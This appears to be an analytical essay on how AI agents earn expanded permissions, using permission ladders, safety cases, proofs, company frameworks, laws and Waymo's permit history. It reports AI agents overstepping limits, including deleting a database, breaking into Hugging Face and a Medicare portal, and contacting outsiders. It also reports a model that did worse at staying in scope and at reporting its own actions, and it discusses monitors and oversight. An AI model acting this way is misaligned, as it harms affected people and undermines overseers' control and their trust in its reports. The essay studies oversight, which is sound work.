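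Fixing failures as they appear makes a system more reliable, but the gains shrink because the most frequent faults show up first. In one set of test data that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, nearly twelve times as much testing raised the average time between failures less than fourfold. A repair can also introduce a new fault that is worse than the old one, and only a further period without failures can show that it hasn't.

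Developers also need to measure a record by the amount of use it covers. A month without failures among 1,000 users covers as much use as about seven hours with 100,000. If a company goes from 1,000 to 100,000 users in one step, that record implies even odds of a failure by the end of the first working day. Adding users in stages lets developers gather more evidence as exposure grows.

### Waymo's record and its freeways

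Driverless cars are the best public example of a machine whose owners extend its permissions as its record grows. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far these cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. American drivers then caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the 3/n rule, showing with 95% confidence that a driverless car does no worse takes 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

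Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, says it has driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, which is almost the shorter distance. It drove many of those miles while carrying passengers, so much of this evidence came only after regulators had given permission. The company calls the record "retrospective validation" and says it judges readiness by other means.

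Waymo calculates that its cars were involved in 82% fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers would have been. An independent study covered by TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) found that Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

But a track record supports a forecast only while the system and its use stay the same. The software engineer Lorenzo Strigini made this point about Kalra and Paddock's argument in an exchange quoted in Jones's *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025). Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have raised a related concern about Waymo, whose data come from urban roads the company had already mapped. In an earlier edition of its safety page, Waymo described its comparison with human drivers as covering surface streets, which excludes freeways.

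Waymo expanded in stages. Until November 2025, its California permit covered the San Francisco Peninsula and San Jose in the north, and mainly the city of Los Angeles in the south, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. Waymo began offering freeway rides late that year. It stopped them in May 2026 after its cars drove through traffic cones and struggled in construction zones, and resumed them in July with updated software, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026).

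The update did not solve the problem. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a closed section of Route 101 where people were working. The next day, another tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) called the company's driverless cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" and barred them from freeways. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides in all five areas where it had offered them, although the order applied only to California (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

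Hundreds of millions of miles of driving had therefore provided little evidence of how the cars would treat a closed freeway lane. The DMV also acted on near misses. Waymo says nobody was hurt on Route 101 and its cars hit nothing. Waiting for an injury would have produced stronger evidence, but the restriction was meant to prevent injuries.

Waymo lost only its permission to drive on freeways without a trained specialist behind the wheel. Its cars still carry passengers on ordinary streets, and they still drive on freeways with specialists, which lets the company gather the evidence it now needs. The DMV has set no date for lifting the restriction, but will do so once Waymo proves that its cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

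### A ladder of permissions

California gives autonomous vehicle companies permission in stages. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must first test its vehicles with a safety driver, then without one, and only then apply to offer a commercial service. Each test phase requires at least 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. The department can also restrict a company's fleet size, locations, speeds or weather conditions without cancelling its permit.

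Companies testing self-driving cars move slowly from one permit stage to the next, and sometimes lose permits they hold. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, 36 companies have a permit to test with a driver, and six have received one to test without a driver. Cruise, a former rival of Waymo, lost both its driverless permits.

The required mileage is a weak test by itself. A car that drives 50,000 miles without a crash could still have a crash rate as high as 6,000 per 100 million miles, at 95% confidence. That is over 30 times the reported crash rate Kalra and Paddock used for human drivers. Since the miles can expose a bad system but not confirm a good one, the rules also require a structured argument that the vehicle is safe.

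A ladder for a coding agent could look like this.

| The agent may | Evidence needed before the next step | Reason to move it down or pause it |
|---|---|---|
| Work on copied files in a sandbox without internet access | Passes on several dissimilar tests, and an explanation for every serious flag | An attempt to get out of the sandbox |
| Read live files and propose changes, which a person makes | A record of sound proposals and no search for extra access | Concealing a mistake, or seeking credentials it was not given |
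| Make changes that a person can undo, under a spending cap | A clean record under live monitoring, and a successful trial of the monitor on past incidents | Any action outside its scope, or a monitor that stops working |
| Contact named outside services | A new assessment of each service it may use | Contact with anyone not on the list |
| Take an irreversible action after a person approves it | No further step | An action without approval |

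Developers should require less evidence to remove a permission than to grant one, because restricting a sound agent by mistake only loses them the benefit of the permission for a while, whereas promoting a flawed one risks the full harm. They can also use the decision rule to determine how far to restrict an agent. Suppose an agent has permission to delete records because its estimated chance of a flaw was below 0.1%, and a strange incident raises the estimate to 2%. The agent should lose that permission and its permission to email customers, but it can keep editing files that have a backup.

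After an update, some of the old record may no longer apply. A new model is a different system, and a familiar model with a new tool may be one too. The cautious course is to repeat every test, restart the agent at least one step lower, and move it up faster than before if it behaves like the old version. Regulators already treat some changes this way. According to a letter from California's utilities commission (CPUC, 2026), Waymo sought approval for a revised passenger safety plan when it expanded its service area, and for a new type of vehicle.

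The pace of releases limits how much trust any one model can earn. With no other evidence, ten weeks without an incident, about the gap between Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.2, imply only a 16% chance that the following year will also be free of incidents at the same level of use.

The surveys of businesses suggest that many organisations extend agents' access without defined steps for raising or lowering it. An agent that starts with broad access has no record of how it behaves with less, and nobody has decided what would be grounds for reducing its access.

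### The safety case

A safety case brings the test results, the operating record and the facts about the limits together into a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) says the argument must begin with an explicit claim, since no system is dependable in all respects and under all conditions. "This agent is safe" is too vague to test. A safety case for a coding agent might have these parts.

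1. **Claim:** for the next 90 days, this version of the agent, using the listed tools on internal projects, will not delete or publish customer data.
2. **Argument:** the agent has no key to the customer database, it does not look for other keys, and a monitor would block it if it did.
3. **Evidence:** a check of the configuration supports the first point, audits and simulated tasks support the second, and a trial on past incidents supports the third.
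4. **Assumptions:** the sandbox contains no forgotten keys, and the simulated tasks resemble the real work.
5. **Conditions for withdrawal:** the company suspends the permission if anyone finds a spare key, changes the model or sees the agent search for credentials.

The list of assumptions is often the most useful part, because reviewers can use it to decide what to check. AISI's July tests, for example, depended on an unstated assumption that agents with open internet access would leave strangers alone.

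The argument for giving a system more resources can rely on what the system is unable to do, on the limits and monitors around it, or on how it behaves when it has a choice. Early in a system's life, the argument can rest almost entirely on the first two. Each relaxed limit makes it depend more on behaviour, for which the evidence is weakest. A safety case makes this change visible, because once the claim "the agent has no key" is deleted, something else has to support the argument in its place.

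A safety case should also state how confident its writers are. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, argue for treating this confidence formally, since people can rarely be certain that a claim about reliability is true. Suppose an expert is 99% sure that an agent fails at most once in 10,000 tasks. In the worst case, the agent always fails if the expert is wrong, so the chance that it fails on its next task could be as high as

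0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.0001 = 1.01%

Nearly all of that total comes from the 1% doubt. Improving the claimed rate to one in a million would hardly change the total, but halving the doubt would almost halve it. Developers with a good test score may therefore gain more by checking whether the test is valid than by running it again.

Sometimes no available evidence is strong enough. Littlewood and Strigini suggested in 1993 that designers should then reduce how heavily anyone has to rely on the software. British guidelines for nuclear power stations, for example, never let a safety analysis assume that critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, so the plant needs separate safety mechanisms to make up the difference. An agent that may delete records only with a person's approval, and only where a backup exists, needs a much weaker safety case than one that may delete them on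 its own.

### What a proof can add

A mathematical proof covers every case that its premises allow, so it can rule out rare failures without waiting for them to occur. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, want powerful computers to run only programs that carry a proof that they are safe. AI would discover how to do a task, and people, with AI's help, would specify precisely what the program must and must not do. AI would then write an ordinary program and a proof that the program meets the specification. The hardware would check the proof before running the program.

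The scheme is attractive because nobody has to trust the AI that wrote the proof. A correct checker would reject a false proof even if a hostile system wrote it. Finding a proof can be extremely hard, but checking one is quick and mechanical. One program that checks proofs in all of mainstream mathematics has only about 300 lines of code.

In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro thought the two really hard steps were writing the verified program and proving it correct. AI has since become much better at such work, as Fable 5.2 showed with Fermat's Last Theorem. Writing the specification is now a larger part of the difficulty.

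Some specifications are easy to write, particularly for the limits around a system. Engineers have already proved properties of an entire operating system kernel, the core program that controls what other software can do. Properties of the following kinds are within reach for suitably designed software:

- Nobody can log in without valid credentials.
- The sandbox's gateway passes no connection that is missing from its list.
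- A run cannot continue after its budget reaches zero.
- A deletion goes ahead only if a person and a monitor have both approved it.

No one can yet prove that an agent has good goals, because nobody has written a definition of good goals that a computer could check. Philosophers don't agree on one even in ordinary language. Even with a definition, a proof would have to connect it to billions of numbers inside a neural network. Tegmark and Omohundro consider the workings of language models too messy for easy verification, and they expect that proven systems will generally not be neural networks. They propose extracting what a network has learned and rewriting it as ordinary code, but the tools for reading a model's internal activity are still too unreliable for that. A goal also concerns effects on people and the rest of the world, so the proof would need an accurate mathematical description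 of those as well.

That last difficulty applies to simpler properties too, since any proof is only as accurate as its model of the real system. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was recording how often a "proved" property later turned out to be false. Without that figure, people writing a safety case can't state how much doubt a proof leaves.

A proof can also be valid but not cover what goes wrong. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database used a valid credential, so a proof that nobody could get in without one would still have held. The agents in AISI's tests reached strangers over a connection they had permission to use. In both cases, a proof would have helped only if somebody had thought to specify that the agent must not delete the live database or write to people outside the exercise.

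## Who decides, and under what rules

For the most capable models, the company that trained them nearly always decides whether the evidence is good enough to relax a limit. The largest developers have each published a safety framework that describes the severe risks they test for, the protections they add and who gives final approval. They wrote these frameworks themselves and can change them, although laws in Europe and the United States now require some of the same steps.

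### How three companies decide

The table compares OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version), Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). All three set thresholds for dangerous abilities, such as helping people make biological weapons, and call for stronger protections once a model reaches one.

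| | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stops a release | A "High" or "Critical" ability without sufficient safeguards | Too much remaining risk in a model that has reached a threshold | No automatic stop; executives weigh the risks against the benefits |
| Who signs off | The company's leadership, advised by a Safety Advisory Group | An unnamed "governance function" | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
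| Who checks them | A committee of the board | Legal, compliance and safety reviewers | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company |
| Rules for internal use | A Critical model needs safeguards during development | High-risk uses need approval at some thresholds | Public analysis of models that add significantly to the risk |

OpenAI applies its Critical rule even to models it never plans to release. In September 2026, Astra became the first model OpenAI placed at the Critical level. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

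Google automatically treats a model below every threshold as acceptable, because it should lack the abilities needed to do severe harm. Above a threshold, Google's governance function must accept the remaining risk before the model is released. For thresholds that concern AI research or loss of human control, it must also approve high-risk internal uses, such as building security systems. This leaves a possible gap, because Google requires its main assessment only before a new model's first external release, though it may run lighter checks earlier. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a critical review of the framework, calls the framework's governance section thin and objects that Google still relies on its own judgement.

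Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the scaling policy, approve the report and any plans that depend on it, then inform the board and the trust. The board and the trust must approve the report only if it relies heavily on the argument that rival models would create much of the same risk anyway. When Anthropic determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed in public, it has 30 days to publish an analysis and can use the model internally in the meantime.

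In the first version of its policy, in 2023, Anthropic committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of ability, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. Anthropic replaced that commitment in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. It now commits to delay a highly capable model in narrower circumstances, for example when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic says it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate, but it isn't obliged to outside those circumstances.

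### Ability and tendency

A framework based on ability has a large advantage because developers can show that a model fails at a task more easily than they can show that it would never choose to do it. But the thresholds concern very severe harm, and a model doesn't need rare abilities to send a false witness statement to the police or deceive the maintainer of a software project.

Once a model reaches Google's threshold for stealth and situational awareness, Google also considers its tendencies. A model at this threshold understands enough about its surroundings, and is good enough at getting past basic oversight, that Google can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control. Google may then accept the risk because its protections work, or because it judges the model very unlikely to have the harmful tendencies. That judgement depends on tests that models increasingly recognise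 as tests.

Anthropic's corresponding threshold also depends on how people use a model. It applies when they rely on the model heavily, give it extensive access to sensitive assets, and can't dismiss the possibility of sabotage. Anthropic expects the argument for safety to rest at first largely on what the model can't do. As sabotage becomes harder to rule out, the company expects to need restrictions, monitoring and evidence that the model doesn't tend to deceive.

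A model's ability isn't always easy to judge. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is met if models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if automation plausibly doubles the pace of progress. If an ordinary year brings a ninefold gain in effective computing power, a year at double the pace brings an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). In February 2026, when an earlier version of this threshold applied, Anthropic said it was becoming harder to confidently rule out that a model had met it, and that doing so required more subjective assessments than it would like.

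### What OpenAI stopped in 2026

In 2026, OpenAI began to act on how its models tended to behave, although its framework was still based on what they could do. Early in the summer, it gave some staff access to a model built for very long tasks. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the model failed in ways that the company's tests had not captured, so OpenAI paused access. It turned the failures into new tests, improved the training, added monitoring of whole runs and gave users more control. Then it restored limited access. This is close to the original proposal, because the restriction lasted until the company had learned from the failures.

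A larger stop followed the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's two-week pause in reinforcement learning and says its largest planned run would stay on hold while smaller runs provided more evidence of alignment. OpenAI now requires such evidence throughout training.

OpenAI also introduced a rule for stopping work. Detectors read a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

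None of this was running on the model that broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). A company that reserves its best monitoring for models it considers dangerous will leave a model unwatched whenever it makes that mistake.

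The clearest decision about tendencies came on 28 September, when OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. According to a Wall Street Journal report covered in *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (The News International, 2026), the company had planned to launch the model in ChatGPT and Codex in October, and the model could carry out more complex tasks with less human help. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said that it did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one on staying within its authorised scope and the other on reporting what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) quotes the company's verdict in its headline.

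The cancellation is better evidence of OpenAI's intentions than any framework, because the company gave up a product. It is weaker evidence that the company's standard for releasing models is right. Comparing a model with its predecessor can show whether behaviour has got worse, but not whether the predecessor behaved well enough. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #195* that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. If the company used the tests that the cancelled model failed to guide the new model's training, passing them is weaker evidence that the new model behaves well.

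On the day it confirmed the cancellation, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which calls for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It treats full safety cases as a goal. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out different protections for each stage: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring for internal use, and safeguards against both misuse and misalignment after release. OpenAI says these stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

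Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct covers the conduct that GPT-6.1 Astra got wrong. It ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). A model must accept being shut down, and it must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Anthropic's models argued less for carrying on after training that rewarded them for accepting failure, which suggests that developers have to train this priority into models as well as write it down. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training when it published the document in September. It plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

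### METR's second opinion on Anthropic

Anthropic concluded that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR examined that conclusion in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of the company's safeguards or alignment training.

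METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It was also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would conclude from reading it.

Anthropic and METR agree about the level of risk but not about how well Anthropic could support its claim. Anthropic's policy allows an early argument to rest on a model's limited ability, so METR's finding isn't evidence that the company broke its rules. But the finding does mean that permission to proceed depends on the part of the argument that each new model is likely to weaken.

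The review also appeared about three months after the date it concerned. By then Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.1, and Fable 5.2 followed less than three weeks later. An outside review this slow can improve the next assessment but can't inform decisions made while the reviewers are working.

### Limits that companies would share

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise as confidence in safety improved and as people became more capable. A developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that the two would rather never build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, than give up human control.

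OpenAI's proposal for shared safety checks addresses the problem that led Anthropic to drop its promise to pause. A company that pauses alone may fall behind its rivals, but it can pause without falling behind if they follow the same rule. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) explains that the first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. The proposal does not specify where the first threshold should be or what a developer must do to pass.

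A shared limit also needs a measure that every company calculates in the same way. Pachocki suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the N tokens that actually occur in a passage the probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

Suppose a passage has four tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8. The product is 1/256, so the perplexity is 256^(1/4), or 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. A better predictor has a lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would be a minimum perplexity that a model may not go below without new safeguards.

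Perplexity takes little compute to calculate and, unlike many benchmarks, remains difficult as models improve. OpenAI published changes in its own scores over time and proposed using the measure alongside other tests.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable. Perplexity largely reflects what a model learns by imitating text, but reinforcement learning can make the model far better at long tasks without improving its predictions of ordinary text. For example, two models with a perplexity of 4 could differ greatly in what they can do with a command line.

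Kaplan also objected that the measure is easy to game and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. A developer at the limit could keep its perplexity unchanged and spend its computing power on reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which models learn reward hacks. This seems a serious objection to using perplexity as the only measure. It is less damaging to the broader proposal, which could add direct tests of agents' work, though companies would have to agree on those tests and keep replacing them as models improved.

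### What the law now requires

Company frameworks helped shape the main laws on the most capable models, according to GovAI. The laws make some voluntary steps mandatory but leave most release decisions to developers.

| Law | Date in force | Testing and release | Internal use | Reporting incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 2 August 2025; enforcement powers from 2 August 2026 | Developers must evaluate models that pose systemic risk and reduce that risk | Less clearly covered if the model is never offered in the EU | Serious incidents "without undue delay" |
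| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Large developers must publish and follow a framework, and publish a report with each new model | They must assess catastrophic risk from internal use and send the state regular summaries | Within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Similar to California's | Similar to California's | Within 72 hours of determining that an incident occurred |

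The EU's code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, sets more exact deadlines. Once a company becomes aware of its model's involvement, it has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

California's law makes it harder for a company to ignore its framework, because the state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation. But the law sets no minimum level of safety for models, and a company that finds its framework too demanding can change it if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company can also end up judging the same model by two standards. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets its legal duties, may define catastrophic risk differently from its Preparedness Framework.

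The definition of an incident matters as much as the deadline. California counts loss of control of a model as an incident only when it causes death or injury. It also counts cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. In many of the 2026 break-ins, nobody was injured and the people deceived were outside the company, so a developer could reasonably doubt whether it had to report them.

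### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not hear of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

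The government learned of the breach at least 63 days after it happened, counting from the last day of June to the first day of September. A rule requiring notice within 15 days of the breach would have meant notice by 15 July. Until a portal's operators know about a breach, they can't close the gap, preserve the relevant logs, check whether anyone else used the same way in, or warn the people whose records were exposed. The delay did little damage because the effects turned out to be minor, but the government couldn't establish that for itself at the time.

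Most legal deadlines, however, start when the company discovers an incident. A developer that takes two months to notice a breach and reports it the next day has met a 72-hour deadline. Anthropic discovered the false statement to the Philadelphia police after 72 days, so a short deadline would have saved little of that time. Incidents are reported quickly only if monitoring finds them quickly, and a company that reviews its transcripts more thoroughly has to report more.

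The three laws also require developers to report to officials in Europe, California and New York, so none of them would have required OpenAI to tell Australia. An international rule could require developers to notify whoever runs the affected system as well as their own regulator. Such a rule would also help other developers, as OpenAI's disclosure in July helped Anthropic.

### What outside investigators can see

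In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI gave outsiders different kinds of access to their work. Under Anthropic's policy, an external reviewer mainly assesses a written argument. The reviewer receives the risk report with only the redactions that the law requires, and may ask questions. Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days. The reviewer must keep confidential information private but may otherwise publish any criticism, including of how the company behaved during the review.

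To prevent conflicts of interest, the policy also says that a reviewing organisation may not have a financial stake in Anthropic, that the people involved may not have close personal ties to its staff, and that the trust must approve the choice. But Anthropic must hold a full review only when a heavily redacted report covers a model that has reached the threshold for automated research, or when the trust asks for one. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can approve the report before the reviewer has finished. Anthropic says it wants to move towards completing reviews before the board and trust consider a report.

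OpenAI instead invites investigators to work in a secure environment on its premises. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the four organisations that will assess OpenAI's safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models. The company's protocols cover discussions with employees, dispute resolution, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and the publication of findings.

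Embedded assessors can examine the monitoring directly, without depending on the company's description of it as readers of a report must. That could have been useful at OpenAI earlier in the year, when a monitor wasn't running. Anthropic's terms have the advantage of a published deadline and a separate body that approves the reviewer. Anthropic has also gone beyond those terms by giving METR wide access to investigate its cybersecurity incidents, so an investigator may get more access than the terms promise.

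METR works with both companies, so it can compare them, but much of the outside scrutiny therefore depends on one organisation's staff and methods. If METR tends to miss a certain kind of problem, it may wrongly reassure both companies.

### Whether developers should decide

Developers know their models best and can act fastest. They have the checkpoints, transcripts and internal tools, and a team with 30 minutes to decide how to respond to an alarm can't wait for a public hearing. The decisions about GPT-6.1 Astra and OpenAI's long-running model show that a company will sometimes stop without an outside order.

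The strongest reason for an outside body is that a developer receives much of the benefit of proceeding but bears only part of the harm. For a permission worth B that could cause harm H, the acceptable chance of a flaw was B/H. If the developer bears only a share s of the harm and considers only its own interests, it will accept

p < B / (s × H)

The limit for permission to delete records that have no backup was 0.1%. A company that expects to bear a tenth of the harm will accept 1%. Fines and lawsuits can raise that share, but not by much if the harm is larger than the company could pay for.

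An outside body may instead be too cautious. If officials take all the blame for an accident but get credit for only a tenth of the benefit of a useful model, they will accept only a 0.01% chance of an accident. Being a public body does not guarantee care either, as AISI's July tests showed.

Competition adds to the case for outside rules. In August, OpenAI slowed Astra because of its possible cybersecurity risks. The same month, Anthropic said that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). Both companies may have been right about their own models, but outsiders had no common standard for checking. Outsiders also can't be sure who assesses the risks inside a company. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded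 the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

Developers increasingly ask for outside rules. Pachocki said in September that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. *OpenAI scientist urges slowdown on AI race amid safety fears* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that he called for shared thresholds that auditors, governments or international bodies would enforce. Anthropic likewise says in its policy that its recommendations would probably work best if third parties decided which safety arguments were adequate. OpenAI says it will build voluntary standards with other companies in the meantime, with or without government support. Established companies may benefit from rules that burden newcomers, so their support doesn't prove that the rules would be good, although by asking for them the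 companies also admit that their own frameworks aren't enough.

Different people can hold the two powers. A developer should always be able to stop its own system at once, without anyone's approval. An outside body could hold the power to refuse or withdraw permission for actions whose harm would fall mostly on others, such as releasing a model with a Critical ability. California already divides the powers this way for driverless cars. Waymo could suspend its own freeway rides, and the state could also bar them.

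Such a body would need unredacted evidence, technical staff and a deadline for its decisions. Without a deadline, companies would finish training the next model while the body was still considering the last one. Moving the decision outside the company changes whose interests count, but the body would still face the weakness that METR found, because it can miss the same flaws if it relies on the same tests.
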